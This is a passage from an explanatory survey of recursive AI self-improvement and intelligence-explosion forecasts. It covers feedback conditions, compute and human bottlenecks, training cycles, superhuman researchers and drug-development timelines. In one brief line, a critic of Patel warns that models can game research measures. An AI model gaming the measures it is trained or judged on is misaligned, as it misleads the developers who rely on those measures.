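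Growth has an asymptote only if the total time needed to climb through all values of A is finite. At each level, the time needed for a small gain is proportional to 1 divided by the speed of growth there. These times add up to a finite total when the speed is A^1.2, but not when it is A × log(A). Ord admits that this intermediate zone is narrow, and that a small change in the returns would push growth out of it.

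The second argument makes the zone much wider. The standard model treats self-improvement as continuous, with every small gain immediately helping to produce the next. In practice, a company has to train, test and deploy a better AI model before that model can do any research. Ord calls the length of one cycle the *generation time*. If it has a minimum, only a limited number of cycles fit into any finite period. Each cycle adds a finite amount, so A can't become infinite in that period, however fast the gains grow.

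Suppose the worked example used a fixed three-month cycle, in which each generation of AI researchers works at the pace set by its own efficiency until the company replaces it with the improved version. The 100,000-fold gain would then take about 45 months instead of 28. Growth would still be faster than exponential, since the first cycle multiplies efficiency by about 1.5 and the fifteenth by nearly 5, but efficiency would not become infinite at month 31 or any later date.

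An asymptote requires the generation time to fall towards zero quickly enough. If the first cycle takes one year, the second half a year, the third a third of a year and so on, the total time grows without limit, so there is no asymptote however large the gain in each cycle. If the cycles take a half, a quarter, an eighth of a year and so on, infinitely many of them fit into one year, and even adding the same fixed amount to A in each cycle produces an asymptote.

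In 1985, Ray Solomonoff imagined AI taking over the work that kept computer speeds doubling. If the first doubling took two years, the AI, running on machines twice as fast, would need one year for the next, then half a year, and after four years the speed would be infinite. The argument is weakest near the end of the sequence, where designing and making a new generation of chips would have to take only a few seconds.

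Ord thinks generation times almost certainly have a minimum. An agent can rewrite its own scaffold in seconds, but such changes affect only a small part of what makes a better AI researcher and would soon stop helping. Better pre-training takes months, and a successor to today's chip-making machines could take decades. He therefore finds it plausible that progress would first speed up as AI takes over the research and the cycles get shorter, then continue exponentially at the new machine speed, and finally level off as software or intelligence approaches a limit.

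This changes how the explosion would unfold more than how dangerous it would be. Ord says that if self-improvement only made progress ten times as fast and never accelerated it again, the world would still get a decade of AI progress every year. He is also less convinced than Davidson that an explosion will start. He told Rob Wiblin in a July 2026 interview that recursive self-improvement probably won't cause one.

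The choice of measure also matters, because METR's time horizon could go to infinity without intelligence doing so. A system that never failed at any kind of task in the test, however long, would have an infinite horizon but might still be uncreative or slow to learn. A time-horizon curve that approaches a vertical line would therefore be poor evidence of an explosion in Ord's sense.

### Feedback before full automation

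Companies haven't automated all of their research, so the condition r > 1 doesn't yet apply to them directly. Cunningham and colleagues, in work that METR first presented in July 2026, derive a condition that works at any level of automation. They state it in *elasticities*. The elasticity of one thing with respect to another is the percentage by which the first changes when the second rises by 1%. Acceleration sustains itself, without more people or chips, if

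(return to research) × (elasticity of research effort to AI capability) × (elasticity of AI capability to software efficiency) > 1

The first factor is r. The second is how much more research gets done when the models improve, and the third is how much the models improve when the software becomes more efficient. In the fully automated model, a 1% gain in software efficiency produces 1% more research labour, so the last two factors multiply to 1 and the condition is r > 1. While people still do much of the work, the product of those two factors is likely to be lower. If r is 1.4 and a 1% gain in software efficiency adds only 0.5% to research effort, the product of all three is 0.7, and the feedback speeds up progress but doesn't sustain an acceleration.

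The elasticities can change as progress continues, so an acceleration could begin and then stop. Cunningham and colleagues call this a "growth spurt". Suppose training depends on two processes that each use half of the computing, and AI is good at improving only one of them. Making that process 100 times as efficient reduces the total computing by just under half, and almost no further savings are possible until AI learns to improve the other process. Some parts also have limited room for improvement. For example, a kernel that already uses 50% of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast. Spurts seem most likely to come from the parts of AI research that are easiest to check, because AI is best at those.

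Cunningham and colleagues also find that acceleration would sustain itself if each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, their measure of capability, made AI research at least 15% more productive. They estimate that each point has added about 9% since coding agents appeared. Frontier models have lately gained about 14 points a year. At that pace, research productivity would grow about sevenfold a year at the 15% threshold, compared with about 3.3-fold at 9%.

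The 9% is based on AI company engineers' reports of their own speed-up, which are some of the weakest evidence on the subject. If people overestimate how much AI helps them, the true figure is even further below 15%. Even so, Chan and colleagues think the gains from newer systems are probably approaching the threshold. METR's *Economics of recursive self improvement* (2026), a note by Cunningham and one of his co-authors, calls their calibration "very loose". It says the most uncertain link is the effect of better models on the rate of software progress, and that an extended and rapid acceleration can't be ruled out.

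Better data would narrow this uncertainty, but only the companies have the most useful figures. For example, nobody outside them knows how much computing power they use to run AI researchers as opposed to experiments. Without that figure, estimates of the growth of research effort, and therefore of r, are partly guesses.

Ord considers even good measurements of the elasticity only limited evidence about whether an explosion will happen. They describe the feedback at the current level of capability, but an explosion depends on what happens at all higher levels. Returns could become much stronger after a measurement below 1, or reach a ceiling after one above 1. He would also track how the elasticity is changing and how much companies could shorten their cycles, and he suggests that governments might require companies to report their generation times for pre-training and reinforcement learning.

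## What could hold the feedback back

The condition r > 1 assumes that AI has taken over all the research and that extra researchers are the only thing a company needs. In practice, AI researchers also need chips for their experiments, may need people for part of the work, and have to wait while each new model trains.

### Computing power for experiments

AI researchers usually find out whether an idea works by training a model with it. A company that suddenly had a million automated researchers but no extra chips would have far more ideas than it could test. Careful thought can make up for some of the shortage of chips, because it helps researchers choose better experiments, stop hopeless ones early or get the answer from a smaller model.

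Economists use a single number, the *elasticity of substitution* (σ), for how easily one input can replace another. It appears in the constant-elasticity production function:

F = (γ × K^ρ + (1–γ) × L^ρ)^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ–1)/σ

- F is research effort, which sets the pace of progress.
- K is the computing power available for experiments.
- L is research labour, human or AI.
- γ is the weight of computing power, between 0 and 1.

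If σ is above 1, labour replaces computing easily, and F grows without limit as L does. If σ is below 1, ρ is negative, so L^ρ shrinks towards zero as L grows, leaving only the computing term, and F can't rise above a fixed ceiling. If σ is exactly 1, the formula becomes K^γ × L^(1–γ), which has no ceiling but grows more slowly than L.

The table shows how many times research effort multiplies when labour grows and computing stays fixed, with γ at one half.

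| σ | 10 times the labour | 1,000 times | 1,000,000 times | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.71 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.6 | 5.7 |
| 0.83 | 2.8 | 10 | 24 | 32 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 | 1,000 | none |
| 2 | 4.3 | 266 | 250,000 | none |

Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) reports estimates from about 0.45 to 0.87 for other parts of the economy. Researchers at Epoch AI have cited an estimate of 0.7 for American manufacturing. If that figure held for AI research, an unlimited supply of automated researchers could speed up progress only about sixfold.

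Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, derive the condition for an explosion in each case. When σ is above 1, the condition is the familiar r > 1. When σ is below 1, ideas must get easier to find as research advances, in which case a fixed number of human researchers could also have set off an explosion. Whitfill and Wu consider this condition fairly implausible.

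If σ is exactly 1, r has to be multiplied by labour's share of research, 1–γ. That share is about a third, so Ho and Whitfill's correction for limited chips divides r by three, which puts all their estimates below 1. An explosion would need an uncorrected r above 3, which is close to the top of even their interval for language models.

So a lot depends on σ, which Whitfill and Wu tried to measure in AI research itself. They collected data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, covering 27 company-years, and looked at what the companies bought as prices changed. Computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. A company that can easily swap one for the other should then buy so much more computing that wages become a smaller share of its budget. Wages did become a smaller share, and they estimated σ at 2.6.

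The result reverses if researchers need experiments close to the size of the largest models, not just computing in general. Those models grew faster than chips got cheaper, so each such experiment became more expensive relative to wages. Yet the companies spent a growing share of their money on computing, as they would if they couldn't do without these experiments. Under this assumption, the estimate of σ is –0.1. σ can't be negative in the economic model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a value of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

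Neither number deserves much trust. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly data on research computing, so they assumed that every company's research computing was always a third of its training computing. Their frontier version holds training computing constant, so research computing can't vary either, and the estimate reflects only how staff numbers moved with prices. They acknowledge that it "could be badly wrong", but they also point out that if raw computing were the right measure, accounting for model size shouldn't have changed the answer. The one-third ratio is also in doubt. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Epoch AI estimate that in 2024 OpenAI used 90% of its research and development computing for experiments and 10% for final training runs. A wrong ratio wouldn't bias σ if the true ratio stayed constant, but nobody knows whether it did.

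Experiments inside the companies could provide better evidence. Besides randomised computing budgets, Ho and Whitfill propose testing how well algorithms that work in small training runs carry over to large ones. Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving teams random amounts of labour and computing. A cheaper version they suggest would vary AI labour instead of human labour. The cheapest option is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing, or both.

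It would be hard to settle anything with such a survey, because doubling labour in the formula multiplies effort by 1.33 if σ is 0.5 and by 1.46 if σ is 2, and no manager can guess precisely enough to tell these apart. A thousandfold increase in labour would make the difference much clearer, multiplying effort by 2 or by 266 for the same two values of σ. AI labour therefore looks like the most promising thing to vary, since a company can put a thousand agents on a project but can't do that with people.

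Forethought makes a similar criticism of the estimates from other industries, where the ratio of labour to capital typically varied only about twofold. Those estimates also compare workforces that differ in size, not ability. Eight AI researchers in one survey guessed that progress would be six times as fast if all their colleagues were as good as the best rather than the median. That is about the maximum speed-up that the manufacturing estimate implies for unlimited labour.

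Forethought's more important reply is that small experiments can predict the results of large ones. When software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments at a given level of capability, so the supply of experiments isn't fixed. A sceptic could say that only near-frontier experiments count, but software progress didn't slow down over the past decade, even though training runs grew faster than the world's supply of chips and so fewer near-frontier experiments were possible.

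The Chinchilla law supports this reply, because developers used models of up to 16 billion parameters to choose the design of a 70-billion-parameter model. But the Transformer's advantage over older networks grew with scale, so small tests would have understated it. The supervision methods that Claude's agents found in a small set-up also didn't transfer cleanly to production models.

Scale-dependent gains limit the feedback even if experiments require no resources. Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme example in which capability equals min(A, T) × T, where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. Better algorithms help only until A reaches T. After that, capability stays the same until the company gets more chips, however good its automated researchers are.

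Automated researchers also need chips to run. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used by coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. Those chips aren't available for experiments, though the company presumably thinks the tradeoff is worthwhile.

Forethought guesses that σ lies between 0.83 and 1. That would matter little at first, since a thousandfold increase in labour would still make research 10 to 32 times as fast, as the table shows. Forethought gives a 10–40% chance that software alone raises effective compute at least 100,000-fold in under a year despite limited computing.

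### Tasks that stay human

Automated researchers would also help less if people still had to do part of the work. If AI takes over a share f of the work and does it s times as fast, then

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 – f) + f/s)

Suppose AI does 90% of the work 100 times faster. The overall speed-up is 1 / (0.1 + 0.009), or about 9. The remaining tenth, which people still do, takes up 92% of the time. Making the AI infinitely fast would raise the speed-up only to 10, while having it do 99% of the work, still 100 times faster, would raise the speed-up to about 50.

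The formula assumes that research needs every task in fixed proportions. The gain is larger if people can do more of the tasks AI makes easier and fewer of the others. *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (Benjamin Jones, 2025) uses a more general model, in which AI's effect on a field depends on the share of tasks it performs, its productivity at them and the strength of the bottlenecks.

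*Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) applies similar reasoning to the whole economy. It uses the term *weak links* for the tasks that hold everything else back. For example, a factory with superb software still fails if its parts don't arrive. Jones and Tonetti estimate that in the United States, machines have improved at a given task at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people have. Automation therefore helps mainly by moving more tasks from people to machines, but the tasks people still do limit total output. Software makes up about 2% of the American economy, so unlimited software would make the country only about 2% richer. The formula gives the same result for an f of 0.02.

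Charles Jones (2026) points out in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that computers invert matrices very quickly, but people still decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test. The large gains come late, because growth accelerates only after machines have taken over the vast majority of the weak links, the tasks that hold back overall output.

Even in Jones and Tonetti's fastest scenario, economic growth reaches 13% a year by 2040. A reply, *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), predicts at least 30%, mostly because its author expects automation to come earlier. Weak links may also matter less inside an AI company than in the whole economy, because nearly all AI research happens on computers, whereas an economy includes farms, hospitals and building sites.

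*An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) describes how partial automation might look within AI research. It compares an agent that optimises an algorithm to a robot that picks apples. The robot quickly picks all the fruit it can reach, and a second robot of the same height can't reach any more. Two agents therefore get less done than two people, even if one agent may get as much done as one person. On a loose reading of the evidence in March 2026, agents could advance an optimisation problem about as far as a professional could in a month before they got stuck.

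In the nanoGPT speedrun, for example, people devised a new training method called Muon that cut the training time by 21%, while two typical contributions from AI systems cut it by around 1% each. On this view, each new generation of AI brings a one-time gain, and then people have to do the rest until a more capable generation arrives. The feedback sustains itself only if the gains from each generation are enough to produce the next one.

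The work that humans still do limits the speed-up, but AI keeps becoming able to do more of it. Each time the human share halves, the maximum speed-up doubles, so halving it at regular intervals would allow exponential gains. The share of Anthropic's research that Claude led rose steeply during 2026. The change was even faster in mathematics. In the spring, AI was mostly solving the easiest of Erdős's problems, and by October it had proved the Unique Games Conjecture with a completely new construction.

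This reply holds only if the last tasks can be automated like the earlier ones, and they may not be. Salvaggio describes a summer 2026 study in which agents were given the research questions from unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, and the papers' authors graded the agents' work. The agents could build the software for the experiments, but they kept pursuing approaches that had plainly failed instead of starting over, and more speed doesn't help much with that problem.

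In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) expects training to fix such weaknesses because AI research has many results that a computer can check, such as a model's loss on text it hasn't seen, how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game, and how many open mathematical problems it solves. One of his critics, Cindy Wu, objects that most of the work lies in defining a measure that models can't game. Patel answers that real breakthroughs improve results on many measures at once. The Transformer was built for translation but also turned out to be good at predicting text and generating images. His answer explains well how an AI system could recognise a breakthrough like the Transformer, but less well how it would think of one.

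Patel also paid for a study of pre-training since 2019, which found that better data contributed more to progress than better network designs did. Most of the gains from data came from filtering and synthetic text. Machine learning researchers do this work without experts from other fields, so it may be easier to automate than it sounds.

### Training time

A better training method doesn't improve the automated workforce until the company has trained a model with it. Suppose a company does 80 days of research before each 100-day pre-training run. AI that did this research ten times faster would cut the cycle from 180 days to 108, making it only about 1.7 times faster. Companies can make up some of the lost time by doing research while a model trains, but they still can't use the results until the next run.

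A company can get around this by keeping the same pre-trained model and improving only the later training, for example by adding more reinforcement learning. Frequent small updates are already normal. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which is about 26 days of progress at the recent rate for frontier models. But the gains from reinforcement learning flatten out as compute grows, so at some point the company needs a better pre-trained model.

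More efficient training also saves time. If a new method needs a quarter of the operations, the same chips can train an equally good model in 25 days instead of 100. The company could instead split the gain, training for 50 days with twice the effective compute to get a better model. If it could repeat this indefinitely, models would improve while training times fell to 25 days, then about 12, and so on. Cycles would then shrink as Ord's asymptote requires.

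Several delays would remain. Each training step starts from the numbers that the previous step produced, so the steps can't run at the same time, even with extra chips. In reinforcement learning, if an agent needs a day to attempt a task, the training program has to wait a day for the result, and developers are moving towards longer tasks. Companies also need time to test a model before they trust it with their research.

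These delays limit how fast progress can accelerate, but they don't prevent acceleration. In the worked example with an r of 1.5, progress still accelerated when each cycle took a fixed three months. The delays do make a jump from human-level to vastly superhuman AI within a few days much less plausible.

### Naam's case against an explosion

In September 2026, the futurist Ramez Naam combined several of these obstacles in *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?* to argue that no explosion is under way. He accepts that AI already helps to improve itself, that it is superhuman in some narrow fields and that progress will be extremely fast by the standards of other technologies. But he doubts that the feedback can sustain itself.

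He argues first that real research is harder than benchmarks, and that OpenAI's own data show agents can reliably automate only short pieces of it. He adds that impressive figures for AI's output greatly overstate progress toward better models, because doubling the code or experiments brings much less than double the progress.

Naam sees no runaway acceleration in the overall trend. Ideas get harder to find, so keeping up even the present pace has taken exponentially more chips and money. Companies may need better AI just to maintain that pace, which would explain how agents could help researchers a great deal while progress across the industry stayed on a straight line. He concludes from the best current data that the feedback would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. He adds that he could be wrong, since forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI.

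In October, Naam (2026) extended the argument to large groups of agents. In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, he doubts that running many agents in parallel brings dramatic gains. One reason, according to Salvaggio, is that copies of one model share the same training and tend to converge on the same ideas. The 10,000 agents that solved the Navier–Stokes problem are an obvious counterexample, although OpenAI's staff steered them and passed ideas between groups.

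Other sceptics reach similar conclusions. Lambert (2026), in *Lossy self-improvement*, expects at least a year of rapid progress but no fast takeoff. Smith (2026), in *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?*, summarises an analysis by the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, who find that AI progress has accelerated but that each unit of it costs more than the last.

Naam's factor of 5 to 10 is reasonable, although Cunningham and colleagues, whose model he uses, give an estimate that implies a much smaller shortfall. They put the effect at 9% per index point, against a threshold of 15%, so the feedback would need to be only 1.7 times as strong. They get the 9% by spreading the fourfold uplift that Anthropic's staff reported over a rise of 16 points, and they call that uplift very likely an overestimate. With Redwood Research's guess of 1.55 instead, each point adds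 less than 3%, and the feedback is between five and six times too weak. Keeping the fourfold figure but counting labour as only a third of research effort gives nearly the same result. Making both corrections would put the shortfall well above a factor of 10.

The calculation's weakness is that it averages over a period in which agents went from doing little for AI research in early 2025 to doing a lot by late 2026. The latest points have therefore probably added much more than the average. Cunningham and colleagues think the effect is growing, and two of them, writing for METR (2026), don't find the evidence for any of the bottlenecks overwhelming.

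Naam's claim about the trend also looks weaker than it did in September. METR's November assessment found an acceleration at Anthropic and attributed most of it to AI. Even if that is right, the feedback may not be strong enough to keep speeding the company up.

Patel gives a reason to distrust any measurement of today's feedback. In 2023, models couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers, and three years later they solved a Millennium Prize problem. He expects AI research to go the same way, because it also rewards persistence and the ability to connect ideas from different fields. If he is right, the feedback could look weak until shortly before it becomes strong. The comparison is less convincing for checking results, because a computer can verify a finished proof with little compute, while the final test of a new training method is a large training run that requires many chips and takes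 months.

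## From human-level to superhuman systems

Human ability is not an obvious stopping point for AI, because it is limited by the biology of the brain. Davidson and Houlden point out that signals travel slowly through the brain, that each connection between neurons can adjust only to nearby activity, and that people don't live long enough to learn from much data. These limits don't apply to software, though computer chips have their own, such as slow access to memory.

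An AI system could outdo people without being smarter, by running in many copies or by thinking faster. The number of copies, their speed and the quality of their thinking contribute to research in different ways, though discussions of superhuman AI often mix them up.

### Number of copies

Once a company has trained a model, it can run as many copies as its chips allow. Chan and colleagues got their figure of 20 million automated researchers by dividing the 10^13 tokens OpenAI can generate a day by the 500,000 tokens a model uses in a run of up to eight hours. They count each run as one researcher's day. An error of a factor of ten in either input would change the result by the same factor.

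| Tokens generated per day | 50,000 tokens per researcher-day | 500,000 tokens | 5 million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^12 | 20 million | 2 million | 200,000 |
| 10^13 | 200 million | 20 million | 2 million |
| 10^14 | 2 billion | 200 million | 20 million |

Chan and colleagues' range of 2 million to 200 million allows for error in the tokens per researcher-day but not in the daily total. Even the lowest number in the table far exceeds the few thousand people who now do this research at frontier companies.

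The estimate of total daily tokens is fairly solid. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?*, which introduced the method in October 2025, reached a similar number in two ways. The first used computing capacity. OpenAI's chips for running models could do about 10^25 operations a day, and GPT-5 probably needed 100 to 600 billion operations per token, which gives between 10 and 100 trillion tokens a day. The second used ChatGPT's traffic of around 4 billion messages a day. At 4,000 tokens each, with a quarter added for other customers, that makes 20 trillion tokens. But most of these tokens go to paying customers. If OpenAI kept only a tenth of its capacity for research, the estimate would fall from 20 million researchers to 2 million.

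The figure of 500,000 tokens is less certain, because a model that runs for eight hours hasn't necessarily done a day's worth of human work. Epoch AI estimated that GPT-5 used 800,000 to 8 million tokens per human workday on METR's software tasks. Epoch AI's own estimate was 7 million workers, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to around 300 million. An older method, which divides the available computing power by that of a human brain, gives about 100,000 workers.

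Chan and colleagues also assume that expert-level AI will cost no more to run than today's models, which may not hold for the hardest research. OpenAI's agents used about 130 billion tokens on the Navier–Stokes problem. At 500,000 tokens a day, that is 260,000 days of work, or roughly 1,000 working years. If one excellent mathematician could have found the proof in ten years, then matching each day of that person's work took about 100 times as many tokens as in the estimate. At that rate, OpenAI's whole capacity would still equal about 200,000 such mathematicians, down from 20 million.

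It is harder to say how much so many researchers would accomplish. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) notes that copies of one model have similar biases, and suspects that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr. *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* likewise acknowledges that AIs could match every individual researcher and still do worse than a human group because their thinking is less varied.

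Trammell expects that developers will eventually be able to make copies more varied, since neural networks are easier to change than brains. Copies are also easier to coordinate than people because they can share code and experiment logs and don't need years of training. He therefore thinks automation could cause a large one-time increase in the number of researchers who can usefully work together. After that, progress might depend on how quickly companies find better ways to divide the work.

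### Speed

Making researchers think faster speeds up research more than increasing their number by the same factor, because some steps have to follow others. Davidson and Houlden model a company that replaces each human researcher with 30 equally able AIs that think 30 times as fast. In their model, the 30-fold increase in numbers makes software progress 2.8 times as fast, and the 30-fold increase in speed makes it 5.5 times as fast, for a combined factor of 15. Both gains are well below 30 because the number of chips for experiments stays fixed. Adding researchers helps less because they also lose time to duplicated work and coordination.

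Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* (2025) guesses that the first fully automated researchers will work at about 50 times human speed. It multiplies factors of 3 for working around the clock, 5 for raw speed, 2 for better coordination, and 2 for handing easier steps to a faster model, then rounds down. At that speed, a year of human thinking would take about a week, though experiments would not speed up in the same way.

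### Quality of thought

A common objection to the 20 million researchers is that more workers don't replace better ideas. MacAskill and Moorhouse's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) mentions a 1999 chess game between Garry Kasparov and "the world". Four strong players suggested moves, tens of thousands of people analysed them and voted, and Kasparov won. Voting is a poor way to combine what people know, so a well-run team might have done better. But the paper also notes that in some fields the best researchers are hundreds of times as productive as their peers, despite having similar brains and education. This productivity is measured mainly by citations, which probably exaggerate the gap because famous papers attract more of them.

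If the objection is right, it also weakens the case for a slow transition. Chan and colleagues point out that if no number of mediocre researchers can replace one genius, models that only count researchers underestimate the effect of making AI more capable.

Redwood Research tries to estimate that effect, measuring ability in standard deviations within a profession. In a profession with 2 million members, the best person is about 5 standard deviations above the median. Redwood guesses that ten times the effective compute could simultaneously yield three times as many copies, 1.25 times the speed, and an improvement of 1.2 standard deviations. It also expects roughly a millionfold gain in effective compute in the first year after full automation. That would mean nearly a thousand times as many copies, four times the speed, and AI researchers about 6 standard deviations better than the best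 human, a larger gap than the one between the median professional and the best human.

The 1.2 figure is based partly on GPT-4, which scored about one standard deviation higher than GPT-3.5 on standardised exams and had perhaps 10 to 30 times the effective compute. Exam scores are a weak guide to research ability, and the essay describes itself as more speculative than usual. It also warns that extra ability might bring much smaller returns just beyond the human range, where there is no data.

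### How training can pass human performance

The game of Go shows how a training method can avoid limiting a model to human ability, as training on human writing might seem to do. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero (2017) started with the rules and no human games. For each position, its network gave every possible move a probability and estimated who would win. A search program used these outputs to explore how the game might continue, which usually led to a better move than the network's first guess. The training program then adjusted the network to match the moves selected by the search and to predict the actual winner, which made the next search stronger.

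After three days of training, AlphaGo Zero beat the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, by 100 games to 0. Its training used no human games, so there was no reason for its progress to slow when it reached human level.

Reinforcement learning on verifiable tasks can pass human level too, because checking an answer is often much easier than finding it. In Go, self-play always gives the learner an opponent as strong as itself, so the difficulty rises automatically. For most other tasks, developers have to keep supplying problems that the model solves only some of the time. This is fairly easy in mathematics, where there are endless statements to prove and a program can check the proofs.

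In many other fields, both the problems and the checks are scarce. Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, argues that models have plenty of text about running a company or negotiating a treaty but almost no record of the steps involved. He compares this to training AlphaZero on chess commentary instead of games. For example, Claude can write convincing strategy advice for the game Dominion but isn't great at playing it. Code is an exception because the text that models train on is the programmer's actual work.

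### Narrow or general superhuman ability

Reed concludes that automating AI research would produce systems that are superhuman at AI research and a few similar subjects, but not at most other things. He argues that even better algorithms that learn from much less data wouldn't help with many tasks, because the relevant data doesn't exist.

He doesn't think simulation would fill the gap either. An AI researcher in a data centre couldn't tell whether a new model was better at winning elections, only whether it scored higher on a test of winning elections. Some of the necessary information, such as what customers will pay for, doesn't exist until people make choices. AI therefore wouldn't gain general ability until companies had deployed it throughout the economy and learned from the results.

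The uneven abilities of the 2026 models fit this account. The models have settled famous mathematical problems, but when they designed new evaluations, METR's staff found none of the designs useful. They were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review.

Todd (2026), in *"Unverifiable" tasks won't stop AI progress*, thinks that people who cite such results confuse being worse at something with not improving at it. He estimates that AI is only a couple of years behind on tasks that are hard to check and is improving quickly at nearly all of them. He argues that most tasks can be checked to some degree, so the usual training methods still work but take longer, and that skills learned on checkable tasks carry over to others. Four more years of current trends would then make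 AI superhuman at many of these tasks. A more efficient learning algorithm could get there much sooner, and he thinks finding one is probably a checkable task.

METR's results show the level of these skills, not how fast they are rising, so they don't contradict Todd. But he accepts that research taste, conceptual reasoning and creative writing may be improving more slowly than average. AI research requires research taste and conceptual reasoning, so a lag in those two skills could delay the automation that is supposed to remove the lag.

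Reed's argument is strongest against a system that improves in isolation, but AI companies don't develop their systems that way. They have billions of conversations to learn from, although a conversation rarely shows whether the advice worked. His argument also seems to imply that people couldn't take on jobs they have never practised, yet they do, and learn as they go. Reed replies that nobody could develop such a flexible learner without a wide range of real problems to test it on. Unfamiliar games and new software projects provide some of that range, but it is unclear whether an AI that learned quickly from those would also learn quickly in politics or business.

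If Todd's two-year lag is right and AI research accelerates in the meantime, AI could be superhuman at mathematics and programming for a while before it has superhuman judgment. Chan and colleagues think this order is possible and would give society more time to respond.

### How far software could improve

Davidson and Houlden estimate how much more efficient AI training could become after AI takes over AI research. They start by comparing AI training with human learning. A brain performs perhaps 10^15 operations a second and learns for about 10^9 seconds (30 years), for a total of about 10^24 operations. They assume that training the first fully automated researcher takes 10^28 operations, which would make people about 10,000 times as efficient at learning. They widen this estimate to a range of 100 to a million times.

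They then list ways in which software could learn more efficiently than a brain:

| Source of improvement | Possible gain |
|---|---|
| Learning from far more data than a lifetime provides | 10 to 100,000× |
| Spending more of the time on relevant material | 3 to 10× |
| Better-quality material | 3 to 300× |
| Freedom from the brain's physical constraints | 3 to 100× |
| Combining the advantages of the most able people | 3 to 10× |
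| Better learning algorithms than evolution found | 3 to 30× |
| Direct communication between copies | 3 to 10× |

Multiplying the low numbers gives nearly 10^4, and multiplying the high ones gives about 10^14. Davidson and Houlden reduce the upper figure to 10^10 because some of the gains may overlap. Including the gap between AI and people, the total possible gain is between 10^6 and 10^16. That would equal 6 to 16 years of recent AI progress if effective compute has been growing tenfold a year, as they assume, or 5 to 13 years if it has been growing 16-fold.

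These numbers are mostly guesses. The largest gain, from more data, comes from applying the Chinchilla law to the brain. The brain has about 10^14 connections but takes in only about 10^9 pieces of data, counting one per second, which is far below the law's 20 per parameter. Nobody knows whether the law applies to brains. The comparison also ignores evolution, which shaped the brain before any learning began. The 10^28 figure may also be too high. The largest training run known in mid-2026 used 5×10^26 operations, and if a model of that size could match human researchers, people would be only 500 times as efficient. Davidson and Houlden acknowledge that the gains they describe are much larger than any on record. The best example they cite is a 100-fold drop in three years in the cost of training a model like GPT-2.

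Ord points out that progress could also stop well before any ultimate limit. Neural networks might be a poor design compared with the best possible one, or the available training data might lack what some skills need. Even a perfect reasoner would have to run experiments to learn new facts and could not predict some chaotic systems.

He also objects that the usual models measure efficiency rather than intelligence. A company with unlimited effective compute might have a system that did no better than people at tasks where no algorithm can rate the answer, because training would have no signal to optimize. Progress could then be explosive by the models' measure without producing an AI that was superhuman in every area.

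The usual reply is that a company can use efficiency gains to train a more capable model on the same chips. Davidson and Houlden estimate that doubling training efficiency helps research about as much as having four times as many copies, mainly because the new model is smarter. They base this on small machine learning experiments and studies of how productivity varies between people. The reply is convincing for mathematics and programming, where more effective compute has kept producing better results. For research taste, it assumes that more compute will improve judgment even when nobody can score that judgment, which Ord doubts.

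## From faster AI research to faster science and technology

Mathematicians could use a theorem the same day an AI proved it, but a drug designed by an AI would still have to be tested in cells, animals and patients before doctors could prescribe it. How quickly superhuman AI would change the physical world therefore depends on how much of each project's time is spent thinking and how much is spent waiting for things like test results.

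### From target to approved drug

A drug project usually starts with a target, most often a protein involved in a disease. The durations below come from an old but still widely cited model that Steven Paul and colleagues at the drug company Eli Lilly published in 2010.

| Stage | Years | What AI could change |
|---|---|---|
| Finding molecules that act on the target | 1 | A lot, because this is mostly a search |
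| Improving the best ones | 1.5 | A lot, though chemists still have to make and test them |
| Making one safe, stable and easy to absorb | 2 | A lot, with the same limit |
| Safety tests in animals | 1 | Little, unless regulators accept substitutes |
| Phase 1 trial: safety and dose in a small group | 1.5 | Little |
| Phase 2 trial: first real test of whether it works | 2.5 | Choice of patients and measurements, but not how fast a disease develops |
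| Phase 3 trial: large comparison with a placebo or existing treatment | 2.5 | The same |
| Approval and launch | 1.5 | Paperwork, but regulators and factories set the pace |

The stages add up to 13.5 years. If AI cut the first three from 4.5 years to six months, the total would fall to 9.5 years, making the process only 1.4 times as fast. Even if AI completed those three stages instantly, a drug would still take nine years to reach patients unless the tests changed.

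Better design could matter more by preventing failures. In the same model, 54% of drugs pass Phase 1, 34% of those pass Phase 2, 70% of those pass Phase 3, and regulators approve 91% of the drugs that remain, so about 12% of the drugs that enter trials reach patients. Many fail in Phase 2 because their target has little effect on the disease. If AI helped researchers choose targets well enough to double the Phase 2 success rate, twice as many of the drugs entering trials would be approved, though none would arrive sooner. AlphaFold didn't help with this because a protein's shape doesn't show whether the protein causes a disease.

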